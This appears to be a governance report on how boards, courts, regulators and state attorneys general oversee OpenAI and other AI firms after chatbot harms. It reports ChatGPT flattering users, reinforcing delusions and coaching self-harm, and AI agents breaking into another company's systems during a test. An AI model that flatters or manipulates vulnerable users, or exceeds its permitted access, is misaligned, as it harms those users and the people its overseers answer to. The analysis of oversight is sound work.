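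The withdrawal restored an earlier version of GPT-4o that had a milder form of the same fault. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had not finished high school, spent much of that May talking to ChatGPT about mathematics. According to the Florida Attorney General, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had broken modern cryptography and told him to buy a subscription to develop his theory. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* reports that Brooks is one of seven plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that it released GPT-4o despite internal warnings about sycophancy.

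In December 2025 a group of state attorneys general asked 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI, to adopt safety testing, clear warnings and recall procedures. The Pennsylvania Attorney General, one of the group's leaders, gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit. OpenAI had in effect carried out a recall in April 2025. It acted quickly because thousands of people were posting absurd examples online. A fault that appears only in private conversations with distressed people won't attract that kind of publicity, so a recall procedure needs a trigger inside the company.

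### Complaints and emergencies

A chatbot company's own software, which scans conversations for signs of self-harm or violence, can alert it that someone is in danger. The company must then decide how to respond, which is difficult.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's conversations about gun violence the previous summer. Some employees wanted to call the Canadian police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no credible and imminent threat. The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since changed its rules for referring cases to the police.

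Judging that decision only by its outcome would be unfair. If OpenAI reported every violent fantasy, it would send police to the homes of many harmless people, and users in trouble might stop confiding at all. But the threshold for calling the police involves a choice between privacy and public safety, so it is a matter for directors. They could approve the rule and then read a quarterly sample of anonymised cases that fell just below the threshold.

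Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if OpenAI detects acute distress. According to Gold, Florida objects that OpenAI alerts parents only in "limited situations" and never lets them request what their child has written. Withholding the conversations is easier to defend than Florida acknowledges, since a teenager may be asking about abuse at home. The limits on alerts are harder to judge from outside without knowing how many alerts OpenAI sends and how many cases it misses.

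### Age checks and parental controls

OpenAI bars children under 13 from ChatGPT and requires a parent's permission for users aged 13 to 17. Until recently it relied mostly on users to give their age honestly. In January 2026 it introduced software that estimates a user's age and applies extra safeguards to anyone who appears to be a minor, according to AFP's *Florida sues OpenAI, CEO Altman over ChatGPT 'endangering kids, deceiving parents'* (2026). If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI uses the more protective settings.

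Florida alleges that none of these measures verifies a user's age. Children can enter a false date of birth, the free version has no age gate, and OpenAI doesn't require a child's account to be linked to a parent's. The state also alleges that tens of thousands of OpenAI's users are under 13. Software that estimates age will misclassify some teenagers as adults and annoy some adults by treating them as children, while reliable verification requires documents or face scans from everyone, which creates a store of sensitive data that someone may steal.

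In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with more parental controls and stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Two months later the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they did (reported in Arab News, *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*). In an earlier test of ChatGPT, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a teenager and obtained advice on hiding an eating disorder from relatives.

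Other companies have restricted minors' use of their chatbots. Anthropic limits Claude to adults, and Character.AI barred minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. OpenAI replies that young people benefit from ChatGPT. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average.

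Those figures are a fair argument against a ban, but they are little help in judging danger. An average of 15 minutes can include a small group who talk to ChatGPT for hours every night, and the teenagers in the lawsuits came from that group. A director would learn more from the number of teenagers who exceed two hours a day. The board should also ask what share of teenage accounts have a linked parent, because parental controls protect only the children whose families switch them on.

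### Advisory councils

OpenAI created its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, two months after the family of a teenager who had died sued the company. The eight members study subjects such as child development, psychiatry and people's relationships with technology. OpenAI asks them what healthy use of AI looks like and how its products should respond to people in distress. The council advises the company's managers, and OpenAI said at the outset that it remained responsible for its own decisions.

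There is some evidence that OpenAI listens to the members. The company said it had consulted many of them individually while drafting its parental controls, including on the wording of the alerts that parents receive. They advised on how to design the controls after OpenAI had already decided to introduce them.

The council faced a harder test over OpenAI's plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The public learned of the council's objection from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the members unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026 and that OpenAI told them it would go ahead. The company then postponed the feature and had shelved it by March, according to the Financial Times. Staff and investors had reportedly raised concerns too, so it isn't clear how much the council's objection mattered.

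The Expert Council can't correct OpenAI's managers if it reports only to them. Transluce, one of the outside assessors, has a written right to take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI could easily give the council the same right. OpenAI could also publish a yearly list of the council's recommendations and its response to each. Council members should want this, since their names lend credibility to decisions they may have opposed.

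### Counting incidents

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how often users show signs of serious distress. In a typical week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so at least 1.2 million people were in the first group and about 560,000 in the second.

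These numbers measure distress, which ChatGPT did not necessarily cause. Many people in crisis go to a chatbot because it is available, and some probably get useful help. OpenAI also reported that its newest model gave the desired response in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The tests were designed to be difficult, so the remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people got a bad response.

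The publication was still a considerable step, and boards at other companies could ask for the same. For the figures to be useful for oversight, companies need to publish them regularly, use the same definitions each time, and include counts of alerts to parents, referrals to police, and complaints of serious injury. Directors could then see whether a new model had made things worse before learning of it through a legal claim.

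### The Raine family's case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. They want damages and court orders requiring age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide, and regular audits by an independent monitor.

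OpenAI denied responsibility when it answered in court that November, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use and worked around its safeguards, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His history bears on causation, and a jury may give it weight. The other two arguments are weaker as a defence of the product. A company that admits 13-year-olds should expect them to ignore its terms of use, and the referrals show that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger but continued the conversations.

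Raine died two weeks before the April 2025 update, so that update can't have contributed to his death. His parents' case concerns the ordinary GPT-4o that OpenAI had offered for almost a year, which makes it more serious for the company than a case about a version it withdrew within days.

### The states' suits

State attorneys general first sent letters and later filed lawsuits. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* noted that the state had hired a law firm that played a leading role in litigation over opioids and social media addiction. Florida, which also hired a private firm, sued OpenAI that June. The table lists the main suits alongside the Raine family's.

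| Who sued, and when | Main allegations | Orders sought, apart from money |
|---|---|---|
| Raine family, August 2025 | ChatGPT coached a teenager in planning his suicide | Age checks, parental controls, automatic end to some conversations, independent audits |
| Florida, 1 June 2026 | OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing it was dangerous, and collected children's data without consent | An end to misleading claims; no data from under-13s without notice and a parent's consent |
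| Eight states, 14 October 2026 | OpenAI misled the public about safety, and ChatGPT reinforced delusions and coached users to harm themselves or others | Changes to how ChatGPT works, especially for young users; limits on self-improving models |
| Texas, 23 October 2026 | OpenAI misled users and failed to verify ages or obtain parents' consent | No ChatGPT for minors in Texas; an independent evaluator to approve new models |

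Eleven states have now sued OpenAI, including California, which sued in November over the Hugging Face incident. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October. All of those eight except Arizona have Republican attorneys general (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

Florida relies mainly on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, but it also claims negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. To prove unfairness, it must show that ChatGPT causes substantial injury, that the benefits don't outweigh the injury, and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. The second point will be the hardest to prove, since millions of Floridians use ChatGPT without trouble. Deception is a simpler claim, because Florida can compare OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT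 "helps keep teens safe by default" with the record.

Florida also wants Altman held personally liable, alleging that he pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. Directors should study this allegation most closely because it concerns how OpenAI approves a release.

The eight states also make a demand that goes well beyond chatbots. Citing the Hugging Face incident, they want to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values (Geo News (2026)). Reuters attributes this demand to all eight states, while TheWrap attributes it to Arkansas alone. The demand is much vaguer than the others, and a judge in Little Rock would struggle to decide whether a model's values were good enough.

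The suits overlap so much that counting them overstates the evidence. Iowa, Texas and Florida all accuse OpenAI, in nearly identical sentences, of helping mass shooters, encouraging suicide and making minors addicted to a tool that imitates compassion. The states also take many of their examples from private lawsuits and newspaper articles. If a court rejects the evidence in one of those private cases, several states lose the same example, though a win for the Raine family would help all of them.

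OpenAI has consistently replied that its protections for young people lead the industry, that "no system can be perfect", and that it wants to work with states on rules for all AI companies, "not just one company". Many of the incidents may also predate ChatGPT for Teens. The states answer that the new version may be no safer, and Common Sense Media's findings give this claim some support. On industry-wide rules, Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said that Congress had more than 150 AI bills before it, most of which had not had a committee vote, and that waiting would be "foolish".

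In a separate criminal investigation, Florida is examining whether OpenAI is responsible for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says that ChatGPT gave factual answers available across the internet and did not encourage violence. That defence is stronger for a single question about a firearm than for extensive conversations in which, according to Florida, the accused also asked about mass shootings at the university.

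An investigation by 42 state attorneys general may prove more important than any one suit. It opened in June 2026, days after OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering. New York's attorney general served a subpoena for records on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies, according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by The Innovation Attorney, also lists sycophancy. The attorneys general have made no joint allegations yet, and OpenAI says it is cooperating. Internal records on engagement would show whether staff warned that flattery was keeping people online, and who overruled them. The Federal Trade Commission has also demanded information from chatbot companies.

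### What a fine would cost

West Virginia sued OpenAI in Mason County Circuit Court, according to News and Sentinel's *West Virginia joins seven states suing OpenAI over alleged risks to children* (2026). Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Civil actions by Attorney General*, a court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation of the state's consumer credit and protection law.

If the court found 10,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty, OpenAI would owe $50 million. That is 0.5% of its third-quarter revenue, which was $10 billion according to Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. OpenAI's operating loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion, so another $50 million would matter little to a board that already tolerates losses on that scale.

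The total penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted one misleading advertisement as one violation, the penalty would be trivial. If it counted every resident of West Virginia, about 1.8 million people, the maximum would reach $9 billion. Florida's law allows $10,000 per violation, so the maximum would be $200 million if the court counted 20,000 children under 13, and $10 billion if it counted a million users. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, was presumably thinking of the larger counts when he spoke of liability in the billions.

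West Virginia also has to prove more than Florida. Its court can impose the penalty only for "repeated and willful" violations, whereas Florida need only show that the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. OpenAI's May 2025 explanation of the flattery problem could matter here, because the company could not claim to be unaware of the risk after that. West Virginia's four-year limit does not help OpenAI, since ChatGPT was less than four years old when the state sued.

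### Changes ordered by a court

An order to change ChatGPT would last and could reach users who never sue, whereas a fine is paid once and leaves the product as it was. Uthmeier said that Florida ultimately needs OpenAI to "change their programming". Such changes might also spread to other companies, as Meta urged its rivals to adopt similar measures after its own settlement.

Court orders can also affect revenue directly. The eight states want OpenAI to give up the profits it made from young users who were harmed, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, lists data deletion among their demands. If a court required reliable age checks before anyone could use the free version, OpenAI would lose some adults who refuse to show a document, and managers would see the effect every quarter.

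Texas has asked for the most intrusive change. According to Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification*, the state wants a court-approved independent evaluator to clear each new model before OpenAI releases it to Texans. The evaluator would have no seat on the company's board, but would have a power over releases in Texas that only the Safety and Security Committee is known to have now. A slow or timid evaluator could keep useful improvements, including safety fixes, from Texans for months. And if eleven state courts each wrote their own design rules, OpenAI could reasonably complain that no single product could satisfy them all.

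How much a court order achieves depends on its details. An order to "stop misleading consumers" would leave OpenAI to judge its own compliance, while an auditor could test compliance with an order to "send a parent an alert within an hour of detecting a suicide risk." Florida's requests on children's data are this specific, but its request on ChatGPT's risks is general. The state has sued the OpenAI Foundation as the body that governs the company, but it hasn't asked the court to make any director or committee responsible for making sure the changes happen.

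## Imposing duties on a board by law, order or settlement

Some outsiders have gone further than Florida and targeted the directors themselves. Stockholders have sued directors who made no effort to supervise a dangerous business, and investors in Google's parent company obtained a new board committee through such a suit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, wrote a board committee's duties into an order against Facebook. Three US states and the European Union have also regulated developers of advanced AI, though the state laws impose few duties on boards.

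### Personal liability in Delaware

Directors of a Delaware company may have to compensate the company themselves if they fail to oversee it. The rule is named after Caremark, a health care company in a 1996 case. A stockholder must prove that the directors either never set up any system for learning about the company's compliance and central risks, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Courts treat both failures as bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty, so a charter cannot excuse the directors from paying.

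For two decades, few of these suits survived a motion to dismiss. In June 2019, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Listeria in its products had killed three customers. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed its factories for months and took rescue financing that heavily diluted its stockholders, as Mondaq recounts. Managers had received test reports of listeria in some plants, according to Skadden (2019), but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of the problem.

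The directors pointed to the company's compliance with food safety regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's response that nominal compliance "does not imply that the board implemented a system to monitor food safety". Directors have wide freedom to design such a system, but the court said they must at least "try".

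Boeing's directors faced the same claim after two 737 Max aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed most of the case to proceed. The D&O Diary (2021) explains that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure, claiming that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the first and the second.

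Both rulings decided only that the suit could continue, without finding any director liable. Boeing's directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for employees' safety concerns and to add safety expertise to its board.

### Why stockholders seldom win

Delaware judges have called the oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory" in corporate law, a phrase that Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* repeats. Carelessness is not enough for liability, so a court will not hold a board liable for honestly setting up a poor monitoring system.

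Procedural rules add further obstacles. The claim belongs to the company, so a stockholder must usually persuade the judge that the directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. The stockholder must do this early, with whatever evidence the company's records supply. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders demand those records, but a 2025 amendment mostly limited them to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

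In *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), the law firm Weil Gotshal advised directors to document their safety oversight in a form they could hand to stockholders. This is sound advice for directors who do the work, but it also lets a board that does very little protect itself with regular meetings and tidy minutes.

Lawyers disagree about how much *Marchand* changed. Jones Day did not consider it a "sea change". *Boeing* (2021), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, placed the Boeing ruling in a series of recent cases in which directors faced possible personal liability after a product safety disaster. Hunton notes the Supreme Court's view that the standard is high but not a "chimera". The later rulings make settlement more likely, since directors who fail to get a suit dismissed face a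 public trial. But the suits that succeed usually follow a disaster, and the money goes to the company, so the families of Blue Bell's customers had to bring their own claims.

### An AI company with no reporting line

Suppose an AI developer has a safety team and a published safety framework, but no rule on when staff must tell directors about an incident. The board's minutes cover launches and fundraising. Then its AI agents break into another business's computer systems during a test, and the developer loses billions in damages and cancelled contracts.

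A stockholder would argue that safety is as central to this company as food safety was to Blue Bell, and that the board had no way of hearing about safety problems. The company's published safety framework would be a weak defence, because Blue Bell's managers had procedures and test results too. The directors would do better to argue that the company broke no law, since Delaware courts are more reluctant to blame directors for business risks than for illegal conduct. California's SB 53 has weakened that defence since January 2026, because a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework now violates the statute.

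OpenAI's directors are in a stronger position than this hypothetical board because the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee already reviews major releases. No public evidence shows that the committee knew about the misbehaving agents before OpenAI disclosed the attack, and directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received. To show that no oversight system existed, a stockholder would have to prove that the committee had no way to learn of incidents. Proving that the system was badly designed would probably not be enough.

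A second incident would put the directors at greater risk because they now know that news of the first was not passed up the company. If they left the reporting rules unchanged and a similar attack followed, a stockholder could argue that they had ignored a warning in July 2026.

Only a stockholder who held shares at the time of the failure can sue on the company's behalf, so neither a ChatGPT user nor Hugging Face could bring such a case. The 2% minimum shareholding for claims about balancing the public benefit should not apply, since this claim concerns oversight. But OpenAI Group's stockholders are mainly the Foundation, investors and staff, who have reasons to avoid a public fight. Anyone who has bought Anthropic's shares since November could sue over failures after their purchase.

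### The FTC's order against Facebook

In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, now called Meta, for violating a 2012 privacy order. The 2012 order required a privacy programme and outside assessments. The new order, which lasts 20 years, also imposes duties on the board and the chief executive. The new order is the fullest US example of a mandate, meaning a duty that an outsider places on a company or its board.

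Facebook had to create a board committee concerned only with privacy. In its majority statement, the FTC (2019) specified independent directors with privacy and compliance experience, chosen by an independent nominating committee. Because Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes, he could otherwise have removed committee members on his own. Facebook therefore had to change its charter to require two-thirds of the votes, more than he has, to remove members for their good-faith committee work.

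According to the FTC's fact sheet, the committee reviews all material privacy issues and decisions. It also has power over the people who give it information. The compliance officers who run the privacy programme need the committee's approval, and neither Zuckerberg nor any other employee can dismiss them, according to the FTC's press release. The committee can also remove the outside assessor, but only if the FTC agrees.

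Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. Anyone who signs a false certificate risks civil and criminal penalties. They sign separately, so a compliance officer who disagrees with Zuckerberg has a personal reason not to go along with him.

OpenAI's memorandum with California does not require an equivalent of these certificates or prevent Altman from dismissing the head of safety systems, whose reports the committee relies on.

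### Whether the Facebook order worked

Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, voted against the settlement. According to Hunton, they objected that the fine and the remedies were too weak for a repeat offender, and that the agency had held no individual liable. The certificates address the second objection only for future conduct.

In May 2023 the commission accused Facebook of failing to comply fully with its order, citing gaps and weaknesses that the outside assessor had found in the privacy programme. It also alleged that the company had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app. It proposed barring Meta from profiting from minors' data. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and fought it in court.

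The FTC's accusations are not a court's findings, but they suggest that the assessor was the more useful part of the design. An outsider found faults in the programme and reported them to a regulator that could act. The committee's contribution is much harder to judge, because its meetings are private and the public record does not show whether it ever rejected a product or refused to approve a compliance officer.

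Stockholders also challenged the 2019 deal. They claimed that Meta's directors had failed to stop privacy violations connected with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained millions of users' data without their consent, and had arranged the $5 billion settlement to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. Zuckerberg and the other directors settled for $190 million, according to AllMind AI's *Meta Settles Cambridge Analytica-Related Claims for $190 Million*. Their settlement with stockholders ended the trial in July 2025, before a judge could rule. If the claim about the 2019 deal was right, Facebook accepted unusually strict duties for its future boards partly to protect Zuckerberg, whom those boards were meant to restrain.

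The committee oversaw only privacy, which also limited the problems it could catch. The states that sued Meta in 2023 accused it of collecting data from children under 13, which is a privacy matter, and of designing Instagram and Facebook to keep teenagers on them, which is mostly not. The audit and risk oversight committee was responsible for overseeing the second problem, along with the company's accounts.

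### Alphabet's new committee

A 2025 settlement of a stockholder suit gave Alphabet's board a new task. Two pension funds, from Detroit and Bucks County, Pennsylvania, had accused Alphabet's directors and executives of letting the company break competition law in search, advertising and its app store. The defendants denied wrongdoing. The funds' lawyers, Scott+Scott, set out the terms in *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlement* (2025).

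Alphabet's board must have a Risk and Compliance Committee that deals only with regulation, compliance and risks to the company as a whole. The audit and compliance committee previously handled these matters along with the accounts. Below the new committee, a council of senior vice-presidents who report to the chief executive must meet at least quarterly. Below that, a steering group of vice-presidents from across the company must meet at least six times a year. Other employees can still take concerns directly to the board committee. Alphabet must also preserve internal chat messages that it used to let disappear, and spend at least $500 million on the changes over ten years.

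In *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing*, Judge Rita Lin (2025) asked what stockholders would gain from the settlement, since the total of $500 million that Alphabet had promised to spend might be no more than it would have spent anyway. She also pointed out that the remedy did not match the complaint. The funds that sued had accused insiders of controlling a board that ignored repeated warnings, but the settlement would mainly ensure that the board received warnings.

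The hearing three weeks later, recorded in *Transcript of Proceedings* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), largely settled the first question. Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, said the company could not easily work out its past compliance spending, but he gave figures for one project to centralise compliance, which cost $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. The settlement's $500 million averages $50 million a year, less than this project cost in 2024. Lin compared the promise to offering her teenage son a minimum allowance of $15 after years of paying him $20. She concluded that the committee was the real gain.

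On the second question, the funds' lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, argued that many problems had never reached the board. Product teams had made deals with rivals and phone makers because each deal made business sense to the team. When warnings did reach the directors, he said, the minutes recorded them and nothing changed, even after European fines of about $8 billion. His first point justifies the new committee, but his second undermines it, because a director who failed to act on a warning while on the audit committee could do the same on this one.

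Both lawyers called the committee the hardest thing to agree on, and Feldman doubted that Alphabet would have accepted it without the suit. This suggests that the committee was more than a formality, since companies do not usually fight over one for a year and a half. Meta's privacy committee does a similar job for one subject, which qualifies Coughlin's claim that no other large technology company had such a committee.

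Lin gave final approval on 30 September 2025 but awarded the lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they had sought (Eslinger, *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask*, 2025). Her court keeps the power to enforce the terms (Bloomberg Government, *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms*, 2025). Alphabet must keep the reforms for only four years, so it could drop them from late 2029. Larry Page and Sergey Brin can also still replace the board that the committee belongs to.

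Feldman told the court that most of the money might go on European AI regulation within two years. The committee's job therefore includes overseeing Google's compliance with the new AI laws. In principle, it also includes overseeing a Gemini chatbot launch that breaks no law but could badly damage the company.

### Meta's children's safety settlement

The main duties in Meta's much larger settlement of August 2026 concern the company's products. The total includes up to $17.1 billion for 47 states and other jurisdictions and $1 billion for Texas (Schwartz, *Meta to pay $18B, make teen safety changes in states deal*). New Mexico, which had won its own case, and Florida did not join, and Florida's James Uthmeier called the payments "peanuts" (Arab News, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*).

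The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must hide like counts from them, check ages more reliably and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will have broad access to the company and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

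None of the duties in that summary falls on Meta's directors. According to PPC Land (2026), Meta's chief legal officer and its chief compliance and privacy officer signed the agreement, and Meta admitted nothing. The deal requires nothing like Zuckerberg's privacy certificates, even though the states had expected to call him as a witness at the trial it ended.

The states relied on the auditor instead. Swift (2026) reports in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that the auditor will work with a bipartisan committee of six attorneys general, and that New Mexico had failed to get an equivalent auditor in its court order earlier that month. Meta had resisted outside supervision in New Mexico, where one of its compliance executives told the court in May that a monitor would slow the development of safety features (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Safety Monitor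 Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*). Three months later, Meta accepted an auditor in its deal with nearly every other state.

Meta's board gains one indirect duty, because directors have to see that the company obeys a court judgment. If the auditor issued a critical report, they could not plausibly claim to have missed the warning. A settlement that sent the auditor's reports directly to a named committee would have made the duty explicit.

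### What AI laws ask of a board

The new AI laws mostly apply to the company and leave its internal arrangements to its managers.

| Rule | Who signs | Must the board act? | What the company publishes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No named person | Only to the extent that directors receive quarterly reports from the internal complaints channel | Safety framework; a report with each new advanced model | Up to $1 million per violation |
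| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The company registers with the state | Left to the company | Safety framework | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | The company, with an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Left to the company | Safety framework | Civil penalties |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | The company, if it chooses to join | Yes; a board committee or another independent body should oversee the gravest risks | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these help to reduce risk | Under the EU's AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

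SB 53 comes closer than the other state laws to imposing duties on a board. It requires a developer's framework to describe the internal governance that will put the framework into practice, but the developer chooses that governance. A company could meet this requirement with a committee of executives appointed by the chief executive. The law also doesn't require directors to do anything with the quarterly reports on employees' concerns.

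New York requires companies to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company that must notify a regulator that quickly will find it awkward not to tell its own directors. The law does not replace an internal reporting rule, however, because the 72 hours may start only when someone recognises the incident, which took OpenAI's staff weeks in 2026.

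Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Directors of most companies already know to meet an auditor without managers in the room, ask what the managers resisted and follow up on the faults. An AI company's board could treat its safety audit the same way, even if no law requires it to.

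The EU code is the only one of the four that assigns oversight within the company. Companies that join agree to divide responsibility for "systemic risks", which include help with chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. A company is presumed to have done this if it gives oversight to a specific board committee or a suitable independent body, and makes named managers responsible for the risks. The committee should also receive independent assurance that the safeguards work.

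The code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and companies that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026.

At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI's revenue is about $40 billion a year. California's maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, and a company of that size takes in that much in about 13 minutes. The EU's maximum would be $1.2 billion. A board could treat the California penalty as an ordinary expense but would have to explain the EU penalty to its stockholders.

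### Choices in drafting a mandate

A regulator who wants directors to do a particular job must first decide whether to name an individual, a committee or both. A named individual cannot easily blame colleagues, and the threat of prosecution gives a chief executive a reason to ask hard questions before signing. But chief executives of large companies sign what their staff prepare, and the signatory changes when the chief executive does. A committee outlasts its members and can challenge the chief executive, though each member may assume that another is watching. The Facebook order sensibly used both. At an AI company, the chief executive and the head of safety could certify every quarter that each serious incident had reached the committee within a fixed time.

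The committee's members also need protection from removal by the people they supervise. Alphabet's settlement improved the flow of information to directors, while the Facebook order did that and also limited Zuckerberg's power to remove them. Where one shareholder or founder controls the votes, directors without this protection risk their seats each time they use their mandate.

The next choice is whether to require a process or a result. Meta's duty to answer 90% of reports within six hours requires a result, which an auditor can check by counting. A duty to hold quarterly meetings requires a process, which directors can follow without changing anything. Requiring results is plainly better where a regulator can define them, as with age checks or alerts to parents. It works badly for the gravest AI risks, because nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model is safe to release. For those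 risks, a regulator may have to require a process, but it can make the process demanding. For example, it could bar a company from restarting a test after an incident until the committee has recorded its reasons for agreeing.

Mandates also need an end date. Alphabet's four-year term is probably too short, since its stockholders' suit alone took almost that long to settle, and a company that never wanted a committee can wait for the term to expire. Facebook's 20-year term is too long for detailed technical rules, and the FTC's attempt to change them led to litigation. A regulator could set a long term for the committee and a short one for the technical duties, with a date on which both sides must renew or replace them. The open-ended term of OpenAI's memorandum with California protects the committee but may leave outdated wording in force.

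The last choice is whether to pay for an independent monitor. The cost is small beside the sums in these cases, and the company can afford it. Meta's complaint about delay is partly justified, because answering a monitor's questions takes engineers away from building safety features. The monitor's independence depends heavily on who can dismiss the monitor. An auditor whom managers hire and can replace has a reason to be lenient, and this could weaken Illinois's annual audits unless the state supervises the appointments. The FTC's rule that nobody could remove Facebook's assessor without the agency's approval is a better model.

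A monitor should also send the same report to the regulator and the board committee on the same day. Directors would then get any bad news from the monitor rather than from a management summary, and could not later claim they had not been told.

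## Enforcing the commitments a company has made

A monitor can report that a company has broken a commitment, but someone else has to enforce it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are responsible for enforcing OpenAI's restructuring agreements. When California's Rob Bonta accepted the restructuring in October 2025, he promised to keep "a close eye" on the company, the news site CalMatters reported. He sued OpenAI a little over a year later, over something other than a breach of the agreement.

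### What the memorandum lets California do

The California Attorney General's memorandum requires members of the OpenAI Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior managers of OpenAI Group every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must help set an agenda beforehand and supply timely information about its operations. The memorandum doesn't require the Safety and Security Committee to be available, so the office has no guaranteed meeting with the directors who can halt a release.

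At least two of the quarterly meetings should have taken place before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) found nothing public about how often the two sides meet or what they discuss, so outsiders can't tell whether Bonta's staff asked about agents escaping from tests, or whether OpenAI would have told them.

The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of these changes:

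- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
- a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The 21-day notice period doesn't start until the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can demand more information. He can also hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation has to pay only for reviews of changes that require notice, so it would not have had to pay for a specialist to examine the Hugging Face incident. The notice gives the attorney general time to persuade the Foundation or go to court, but he cannot veto the change.

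Disputes about the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and he reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI had left any out, he could argue that his promise no longer bound him. That threat weakens with time, because a judge would hesitate to undo the restructuring when investors have since put billions of dollars into the company.

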